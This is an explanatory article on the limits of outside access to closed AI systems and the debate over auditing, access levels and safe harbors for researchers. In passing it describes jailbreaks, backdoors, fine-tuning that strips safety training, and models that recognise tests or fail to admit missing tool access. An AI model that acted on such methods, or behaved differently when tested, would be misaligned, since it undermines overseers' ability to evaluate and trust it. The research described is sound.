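# Limited access to training data and closed systems as a barrier to third-party AI safety research

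## How a closed AI system is built and what outsiders can see of it

Third-party AI safety research is the study of AI systems by people who do not work for the companies that make them. They test, for instance, whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions or whether the safeguards a company describes work. Many of the most capable systems are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model, the data it learned from and the surrounding software on its own servers. Everyone else uses the product through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests and receive answers.

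Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that some researchers had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get access to a suitable model. Others could measure a model's behavior but often could not explain it, because they knew too little about how the company had built the model.

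### One request, from the keyboard to the reply

A person might ask a chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix. This is an ordinary safety question, but someone who wanted to make a toxic gas at home would ask roughly the same thing, so safety software may well block it.

A question can reach a closed model through the app, where a person types it and reads the reply, or through the API, where a program can send it ten thousand times overnight with small changes of wording. Either way, the question is tied to an account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a more cautious setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and separate rules for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Two people can therefore send the same question and get different answers, and neither answer has to include the reason.

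Before the model receives the question, the company's software adds a system prompt, a text containing standing instructions on tone, rules and current facts. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that most language models have one and that not every company publishes its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains on its documentation page *System prompts* that its apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and that for current models it publishes one version of the core text, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Its updates to that text do not apply to the API, so a researcher who tests Claude through the API is testing something a little different from what app users talk to. OpenAI's own figures on deception have a similar gap, because it tested Astra without the standard prompt that its products include to discourage deception.

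The request next goes through an input filter, if the system has one. This is a separate program, often a small one, that checks the request before the model gets it. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government offers on its AI Guardian platform, built to catch local slang and acronyms that general-purpose filters miss. The same program can screen both the user's request and the model's reply. If an input filter blocks the cleaning question, the model never receives it. The user sees a notice or a stock apology, but not the filter's score or the threshold it crossed, which the developer keeps.

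If the question passes, the model takes in the system prompt and the question together and produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can be answered one time and refused the next. A refusal in the strict sense happens at this stage. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, and the model generates the refusal token by token like any other text. Many recent models also write a chain of thought before the answer, and the developer can read these working notes in full even where the user cannot.

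Other checks can run while the model is still working. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on that model's safeguards, describes classifiers that read activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing a reply) and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the action, whereas in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

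For some questions, the model uses a search tool. It writes a query, the tool returns web pages, and their text becomes part of the input the model uses to write its answer. An app may show links, but users cannot rely on the reply to report what happened. OpenAI tests for this by giving models tasks that would normally need a search while the tool is unavailable, then counting how often the final message fails to admit it. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The developer's record of tool calls would show whether the model had looked up a fact. Without that record, an outsider may attribute to training something the model found on the web.

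The finished reply then goes through the output filter. In the simplest design, the filter blocks a bad reply and the user gets a fixed message. Other designs are less visible to the user. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) models a system that rewrites a flagged reply, either into a safer answer or into a refusal suited to the conversation, then filters the new text and blocks it only if it is flagged again. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes a guard program that checks messages in both directions between user and model. When a reply fails a check, the guard can send the model a hidden request to repair it, and the user receives either the corrected text or a fixed sentence. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a study in which paid participants compared chatbot replies, the researchers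 ran every reply through OpenAI's moderation classifier. When the classifier flagged a reply, their software suppressed it and generated others until one passed, and participants saw only the one that passed.

So a polite refusal to the cleaning question may come directly from the model or from a rewriting step. A bland, helpful answer may also have been rewritten once or twice before the user saw it.

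*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a log of each exchange that contains a risk score, the signals that contributed most to it and the version of the policy in force, stored alongside the ordinary moderation decisions. This is a design sketch with no validated deployment, but a company that runs several filters would need a similar log to find its own mistakes. Even with a complete log, somebody would still have to judge whether a flagged text was harmful.

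### How the company made the model

All of this takes seconds and uses a model the company has already trained. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous collection of text, and now images and sound too. The model predicts each next token in this data, and the developer adjusts the model slightly after each error.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, enough to fill over a hundred million books at 100,000 tokens each. The data also includes more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It came from web crawling, public and private datasets and, subject to users' settings, interactions with products such as ChatGPT.

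Developers filter such a collection before training on it. OpenAI says it removes duplicates, checks quality and takes steps to reduce personal information. To keep out illegal material, it may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones. Outsiders can learn from this that filters exist, but not what they missed. The summary is similarly general about sources. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The form includes a request for the most relevant domain names that the company crawled, but OpenAI gives categories instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. The system card has one sentence on where the training data came from.

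After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so the developer post-trains it. The developer first trains it on example conversations, then has people or other models judge its replies and uses reinforcement learning to make the better-rated kind more likely. Most refusals come from post-training. OpenAI trained Astra to handle dangerous biology questions using synthetic examples, examples from real use, and semi-synthetic examples built from threat scenarios. It also had experienced professionals create examples of office work, and it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and other models it does not name. Astra therefore learned partly from earlier models, each with its own training data.

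Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. Each passage in the training data changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later passages change the same weights again, so after trillions of tokens no weight belongs to any one source. Models do memorise some passages and can repeat them, but nobody, including the developer, can look up in the weights whether a certain web page was in the training data. The developer can search the data itself if it kept a copy.

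### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines four terms for what an outsider may see. Black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing, and the paper adds outside-the-box. The cleaning question gives an example of each.

| Kind of access | What the researcher gets | What a researcher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
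| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Ask the question in 500 wordings and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information such as token probabilities | See that a reply which complied had a 48% chance of opening with "Sorry" |
| White-box | The model's weights, activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make), and the ability to fine-tune, that is, train further | Train a copy on a few new examples and see whether the refusals vanish |
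| Outside-the-box | Information on how the company made and runs the system: training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results | Search the training data for pages on mixing cleaners, or read in the log which filter fired |

White-box access to a model does not include access to its training data. Casper and colleagues chart which audit techniques each kind of access permits, and an auditor with full white-box access still cannot evaluate the data. Bucknall and Trager also separate the two, listing inspection of a model's training data under "meta" and inspection of its parameters under another heading. A company can publish all of a model's weights without releasing the data used to train it.

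The filters are separate programs, so the weights do not contain them either. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Later authors have divided the four kinds of access more finely.

### Who the outsiders are

University researchers mostly have the same access as any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the public access available to ordinary users. That access requires an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers working in good faith without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Journalists also generally start with the public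 product and whatever the company decides to publish. The VentureBeat article on system prompts, for example, followed Anthropic's decision to post them.

Organisations that test models by invitation can get much more access. Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested it with the production classifiers switched off. SecureBio also received a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual refusals on biology. Such testing can still be black-box, with evaluators limited to sending inputs and reading outputs, but when the classifiers are off, any refusal must come from the model itself. OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company, for cyberattack tests.

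Brundage and colleagues mention a small but growing number of collaborations in which government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried out deeper access, including to chains of thought and internal documents. The time evaluators get with a model can still be short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

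Usage of "third-party" varies. Brundage and colleagues apply it to both invited and uninvited assessors. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves it for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones second-party, because a contract can compromise independence. The broader sense is more convenient for comparing access, because a university group with an ordinary account and an institute with internal documents face the same two questions, though not equally often.

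Outsiders cannot see what was in a closed model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws during training had inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw that the test supplied, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became known after the model's knowledge cutoff. Someone who has only the first score and cannot search the training data cannot tell how much of that score reflects skill.

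It can also be unclear which part of a closed system withheld an answer. Longpre and colleagues ask whether a moderation filter caught the request, the model itself abstained, or the interface cut off a reply that the model had already written.

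## The case for giving researchers the data and the internals

Researchers who want deeper access argue that questioning a closed system is a poor substitute for examining its internals and how its developer made it. Casper and 20 co-authors, mostly from universities and research groups, make this argument at length in a 2024 paper. They compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

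### What questions and answers leave out

A tester can try only a tiny part of what users might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible twenty-token requests. Testers therefore have to guess which requests matter, and this works badly for failures that ordinary test sets do not cover, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make an otherwise normal model misbehave).

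A test that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 random requests from ordinary use and none fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand, or a thousand failures a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. Attackers would not choose requests at random, so the risk from them could be much higher. A limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but cannot prove that there are none without further assumptions.

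Engineers usually trace a fault by testing parts one at a time, which black-box access prevents. If a system answers 2% of dangerous questions, the model may be refusing nearly all of them by itself, or it may be answering readily while a separate filter blocks most of the answers. Both systems would get the same score, but the second would be far more dangerous if someone bypassed the filter or stole the weights.

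A system's test score also depends on who wrote the questions. A hiring tool, for example, could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer that knows the test can correct a system's answers on the tested cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

Asking the system to explain itself does not help much. Casper and colleagues review research which found that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. A chatbot that declines the question about cleaning products will give a reason if the user presses it, but it generates that reason the same way it generated the refusal. A tester can instead change one detail of the request and see whether the answer changes, but such methods often fail to identify the real cause.

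Other problems start in the training data and may never show up in a test. Auditors of widely used public datasets have found hateful and sexual material, including child sexual abuse content, that others had overlooked. Auditors also need the data to investigate whether someone planted harmful examples in it or whether it included test questions, as OpenAI suspected with Astra and ExploitBench.

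### What an auditor could do with more

Gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output, so an algorithm can use them to work towards a successful attack instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change slightly the way a pixel can, but working methods exist. The prompts they produce often look like nonsense, and a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

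Attackers without access to the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2 produced several of the most effective attacks on them by using an open model's internals to build the attacks, then trying them on the closed models. Casper and colleagues count this in favour of white-box methods, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes manage with another model's internals. They also accept that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models.

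Internals could also give evidence that a problem is absent. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as each and compare the replies, but the results cover only the questions asked. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably does not track the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. A successful classifier is weaker evidence that the model panders, because a model may hold information that it never uses. The tools for reading activations are also imperfect, so a classifier may fail only because the auditor used the wrong method.

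Fine-tuning helps show whether a dangerous ability is gone or merely suppressed. Several research groups have undone nearly all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check before release whether such an ability remains, while one who can only ask questions may see only refusals.

Company records also help auditors decide what to test. Auditors who know which tests the company has already run can run different ones. If they learn that the people who rated the model's answers came from a narrow group, they know which biases to look for.

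Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access. They argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives regulators and the public false confidence. They also worry that early habits will become rules. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

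The paper describes white-box and thorough outside-the-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for rigor, since the incentives of auditors and developers can still pull an audit away from the public interest. Its case rests on a review of earlier research, whereas later experiments gave auditors different levels of access and compared the results.

### What researchers lost without access

Bucknall and Trager had looked at access in practice a few months earlier. They collected 66 AI safety papers in April 2023 and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

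| Research area | Model built by the researchers' own organisation | API | Open model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as people want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how a model works inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (withstanding attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

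None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied a model built by the authors' own organisation, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. The sample favours industry because the search began with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited those publications. It is therefore a better guide to what access each kind of research needs than to how much work each group does.

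The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Seven of them, all primarily academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they took on. One wanted to study how a model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning, which is impossible without permission to fine-tune. Another was interested in variable binding, where a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses the letters in their place. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, so the models whose internals researchers could inspect were poor subjects for the study.

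Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. One studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training on people's ratings. If a model trained this way does something worrying, it may have copied the behaviour from its training data or learned something unexpected from the ratings. The second possibility is more troubling because the model could apply what it learned in situations that nobody has tested. The interviewee could not tell which had happened without the data.

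Bucknall and Trager found the same difficulty in published work. A writer known as janus attributed a model's odd behaviour to RLHF, then learned from several credible sources that the developer had not used RLHF on that model. The observations were still valid, but RLHF could not explain them. Wei and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions, but left out a comparison between OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 because they could not establish that the two had started from the same base model.

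But many evaluations at that time needed only black-box access, provided researchers could automate their queries. Interviewees saw plenty of useful work still to do this way, and some worried more about the cost of running enough queries. They did expect behavioural tests to become less adequate as models grew more capable.

Support for giving researchers access to model internals was weaker. Interviewees agreed that interpretability would be valuable if it matured, but one was fairly confident that no existing approach could support confident claims about safety. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which they thought had made barely any progress in 30 years on understanding how the brain works. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a special API for researchers, with fine-tuning, token probabilities and information about training data. They left out weights and activations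 because these were too sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. The 2023 evidence therefore gave researchers a stronger case for learning how a company had trained a model than for examining its internals. Bucknall also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which argues for much more access, though for auditors rather than for researchers in general.

### What six companies offered in 2024

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared the access that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection provided. Harrington and Vermeulen chose companies that already had some kind of access programme or reporting tool, so these were among the more forthcoming developers.

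OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection invited outsiders to test models before release, mostly on risks the companies themselves considered important. These three companies and Cohere let researchers apply for subsidised API access. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in API credits to a US government pilot programme for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic gave credits to the same programme, but not for research on model safety. Researchers could query models automatically and fine-tune them through many of the APIs, and OpenAI's also showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens.

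Researchers often could not get base models, the versions without some of the safety training. They need these to see what a model would do if its safeguards failed. They also could not reliably get model families, sets of related models that differ in size or training.

They also lacked access to filters and moderation systems, which companies can change quickly and without notice. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of two image generators, OpenAI's Dall-E and Google's Gemini, which both had a component that added text to users' prompts asking for diverse pictures of people. Someone who used these products to study bias in the underlying model would also have been measuring the effect of the added text. If the company changed that component the next week, another researcher could repeat the study exactly and get a different result.

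The leading developers did not give researchers any of their training data. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the legal and commercial risks made this unlikely to change. They reported that researchers wanted, at a minimum, documentation of where the data came from and how the developers had processed it. OpenAI's 2026 summary for Astra only partly meets this minimum.

### The position in 2026

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included academics, officials and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, published in July, describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access to models and organisations allows more outside scrutiny, and that secure facilities and procedures can make such access possible.

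Few people would dispute the claim about scrutiny, because an auditor with more access can do everything an auditor with less access can do, and more. But the claim does not establish that audits with deeper access find more problems in practice, or that the gain justifies the cost and the security risk. The statement acknowledges trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, and a gap between the secure facilities that are possible and those in use. Its passage on access does not mention training data separately.

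The statement is also not an independent check on the 2024 argument, because Casper was one of the statement's three lead writers and its passage on access cites his paper. Participants from many institutions commented on the drafts. This is good evidence that the view has become respectable, including among people who work for developers, but it is not a survey of the field.

The case has also grown stronger since 2023 because some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research evaluated a Claude 4.6 model, its outputs referred to a possible test so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more test questions will not reveal the problem, but an auditor who can read or alter its activations at least has another way to look for it. However, several of the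 remedies in the Singapore statement, such as removing the clues that reveal a test, do not require access to the model's internals.

The statement leaves open what level of access is appropriate for which evaluations. For some of them, black-box access may still be enough.

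## The case for testing from outside

Some auditors see little need for a model's weights or training data. They think an audit should establish whether a system harms people, which depends on what the system does. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, made this argument in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She said Casper and colleagues were wrong about all five limitations of black-box access they had listed.

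### O'Neil's five answers

Casper and colleagues said that black-box testers must guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replied that she does not guess, but collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. She does not try to understand the algorithm, which she thinks even its programmers don't really understand.

She accepted that an auditor working this way cannot study a system's parts separately, but she didn't see that as a flaw. If software from Optum, an American health company, leads to bad treatment of Black patients, the auditor's job is to find that out, and whoever repairs the software can work out what went wrong. Nor did it trouble her that black-box tests give little help with repairs, because an auditor who also did the repairs would have a motive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

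O'Neil does not mind if a hiring tool's reasoning is biased as long as the tool keeps passing a discrimination test, though she would want a battery of tests instead of one. She also agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but only because she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

So she accepts three of the five points as accurate descriptions but disputes what an audit is for. Her view suits a law like New York City's Local Law 144, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses as a case study. Since 2023, employers there may use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects applicants of each sex and race. If it selects 30% of men and 25% of women, an auditor with records on about 1,250 of each would have an 80%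 chance of detecting the gap without access to the model's weights.

The auditor would need the records, though, which O'Neil gets from companies or through regulators that require them. An ordinary ChatGPT user cannot see what ChatGPT told other people, and logs of those conversations are a form of outside-the-box access. Her argument is a good reason to ignore a model's internals in this kind of audit, but not a good reason to limit outsiders to an ordinary account.

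### Why start with the finished system

Google made a version of the same argument in a 2021 statement to the EU, saying it preferred input/output auditing to reading source code. Google was lobbying on rules that would apply to its own products, but its claim is modest. The source code of a modern model describes how to train and run it, but most of what determines its answers is in the weights, so reading the code would be a slow way to find out what the model does. This doesn't settle whether an auditor would learn more from the weights or the training data.

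Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported on draft rules that would let the European Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade group, replied that API access should be the preferred method for safety evaluations when documents are not enough, and that the rules should clearly distinguish it from deeper access.

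Cen and Alur, computer scientists at Stanford and MIT with no product to defend in the paper, give a better argument for starting with outputs. They consider four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model (its design without the weights) and the finished model. Only the finished model shows how the product behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, because the result also depends on the design, the training settings and the random starting weights. An auditor who has read all the data may therefore suspect a bias but cannot tell how the product will behave. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well.

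They also see practical advantages. The auditor can try situations that have not yet come up, which O'Neil's historical records do not allow. The same test works on different companies' models and keeps working after a company changes its training method. Testing is also cheap enough to repeat, and the company has to reveal little about how it built the system.

Human recruiters can behave differently when an auditor is watching, but Cen and Alur wrote that an AI system's answers to test queries are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That claim no longer holds, because some recent models recognise tests and a system's answers can vary with the account and the system prompt. Testers now have to show that the system they are testing is the one people actually use.

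Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum that is not always sufficient. It cannot show what the developers intended, which often matters in US law, or whether they followed good practice. To decide what else an auditor should get, Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that a hiring tool is fair, and sets how often the test may wrongly flag a fair tool or pass an unfair one. The auditor can then work out what evidence the test needs, and ask for more access only if queries cannot supply it.

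Cen and Alur's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both groups want auditors to be able to query the system, and both expect some audits to need more. They differ on the default level of access. Casper and colleagues want deep access, with safeguards against leaks, wherever an audit calls for high scrutiny. Cen and Alur want a reason for each step beyond queries, and think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

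### Causes and rare harms

Output tests are weaker when the auditor needs to know why a harm occurs. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it in 2021 from a whistleblower. An outsider with enough test accounts might have shown that the feed favoured angry posts, but would have had trouble tracing this to the extra weight given to emoji reactions.

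O'Neil would leave that tracing to the engineers. With a closed system, only the company's engineers can do it, so her division of labour depends on whether they want to fix the problem and whether outsiders believe them when they say they have. Rerunning the original test would not confirm the fix, because the company would know the test by then.

Rare harms are the other difficulty, because a few thousand test requests will probably miss them. Company logs can help, since a busy service will eventually produce even a one-in-a-million failure, if anyone can spot it. But logs only record harms after they happen, which is too late if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester can at least choose questions aimed at the danger instead of sampling at random, and a later experiment found that extra queries can replace internal access in some audits.

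### Many testers whom no company chose

Another argument for outside testing is that many more people can use the public product, and some will try things that neither the company nor its approved evaluators thought of. A company can give approved evaluators far more access than an ordinary user gets, and can even bring some of them in to work alongside its staff, but it chooses who they are.

Longpre and colleagues argued for outside testing in 2024, citing flaws that outsiders had found after models were released. Researchers had got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and by using persuasion. Others had removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's API, with methods the developer could not detect. A developer's safety team may be too small and too alike to foresee what users worldwide will do.

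Longpre and colleagues also doubted that approved evaluators could be fully independent. They reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes, while people without connections might never hear back.

These discoveries are good evidence that outsiders find real flaws. But Longpre and colleagues did not compare many people with accounts to a few people with deeper access, so the discoveries do not show that the larger group finds more. The paper also cites Casper and colleagues in saying that rigorous research needs more access than proprietary systems usually provide. The public can test a system only after a company releases it, which is late if a flaw could lead to irreversible harm.

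### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Anyone can buy an account, but the contract that comes with it may forbid safety research. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of this testing, including jailbreaks and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies wrote these rules to deter misuse, but they can also use them to close a researcher's account or sue.

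Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check how many suspensions there were or what led to them. They added that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

In one reported case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney then added penalties for such research to its terms.

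Even rare account suspensions can change what researchers study, because someone who loses an account loses it for every other project too. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether, so it may understate the problem.

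Researchers can avoid suspension by testing an open model such as Llama 2 on their own computers. But then they are not studying the closed products that most people use.

### What a safe harbor would protect

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company agrees not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher follows established rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. OpenAI, for example, had recently answered the New York Times's lawsuit partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model was hacking.

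The company would not have the final say on what counts as good faith. A researcher would have to justify the work afterwards, in court if necessary, so someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm could not claim protection. The promise also could not protect researchers from criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to make an image generator produce certain material, even as a test, and only a government can grant an exception.

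The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. Researchers are hard to tell from attackers when both send the same dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, nonprofits or public bodies decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could keep that decision but publish its criteria, answer applications and appeals by a deadline, and give reasons for its decisions.

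Neither option makes testing as open as the argument requires. If universities approve researchers, someone still decides who can do the testing, and an artist without a university affiliation might be excluded. Anyone can use an appeals process, but it helps only after the company has closed their account.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbor for security research to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. At that time, Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

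*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for the flaws researchers find, and company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. It also calls for a shared way to send each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor built partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws. A company that adopts it promises to waive, "on a limited basis", any terms that would interfere with the research. The company also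 promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections.

The statement is close to the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It does less to protect researchers' accounts, because it provides no appeals process and no outside body to judge good faith. It covers only research that people report to the company while the programme is active, and only on the company's own systems. A researcher who tests a model through another firm's app might therefore need permission from both companies. The statement is a template for companies to adopt and does not name any that have.

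In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which invites outsiders to report meaningful safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. In 2024, most companies' safe harbors did not cover these risks.

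## The case for withholding access, and the safeguards proposed in reply

Developers of closed systems rarely explain in detail why they deny researchers access. Some of their reasons appear in court filings and technical reports, and others come from researchers who have tried to consider the companies' perspective. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) covers what a developer might want to hide and why. The reasons differ for training data, weights and filter logs, so a safeguard that addresses one concern may not address another.

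| Reason for withholding | Training data | Weights | Filter logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong: choice of sources, costly human feedback | Strong: the product of the whole training process | Some: a good filter is worth money |
| Theft of the model | Weak: data helps a copier but is not the model | Strong: whoever has the file has the model | Weak |
| Personal data | Strong | Some: models memorise a few passages | Strong: logs contain users' conversations |
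| Copyright liability | Strong | Some, again through memorised passages | Weak |
| Misuse | Some: helps attackers plan poisoned data | Strong: fine-tuning can remove safeguards | Strong: shows what gets past the filter |
| Staff time | Applies | Applies | Applies |

### Trade secrets

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in court. A California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data from January 2026. xAI sued in December 2025, calling its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also said the law violated its right to free speech, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported.

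California's AI training data law requires only summaries of the data, which Sokhansanj (2026) describes as high-level in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Hattingh, in another commentary on the case, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But a company can publish a vague summary and still have good commercial reasons not to let anyone search the data.

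Training methods are valuable too. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" when it left the design of GPT-4 out of its technical report, although it had described GPT-3's. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing power to reach the same performance.

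One answer is to let researchers analyse the data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a system built by the nonprofit OpenMined and tried in 2023 at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data to write and test their code with. The researchers then submitted the code with an explanation of what they wanted to know. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the submission and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers received only the result. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

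The company could have refused the question, though, as could the owner in every deployment that Beers and Toner describe. A company with this veto may approve mainly the questions it expects to do well on. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline. The system works, but Dailymotion used it on a recommendation algorithm, not a frontier model's training data.

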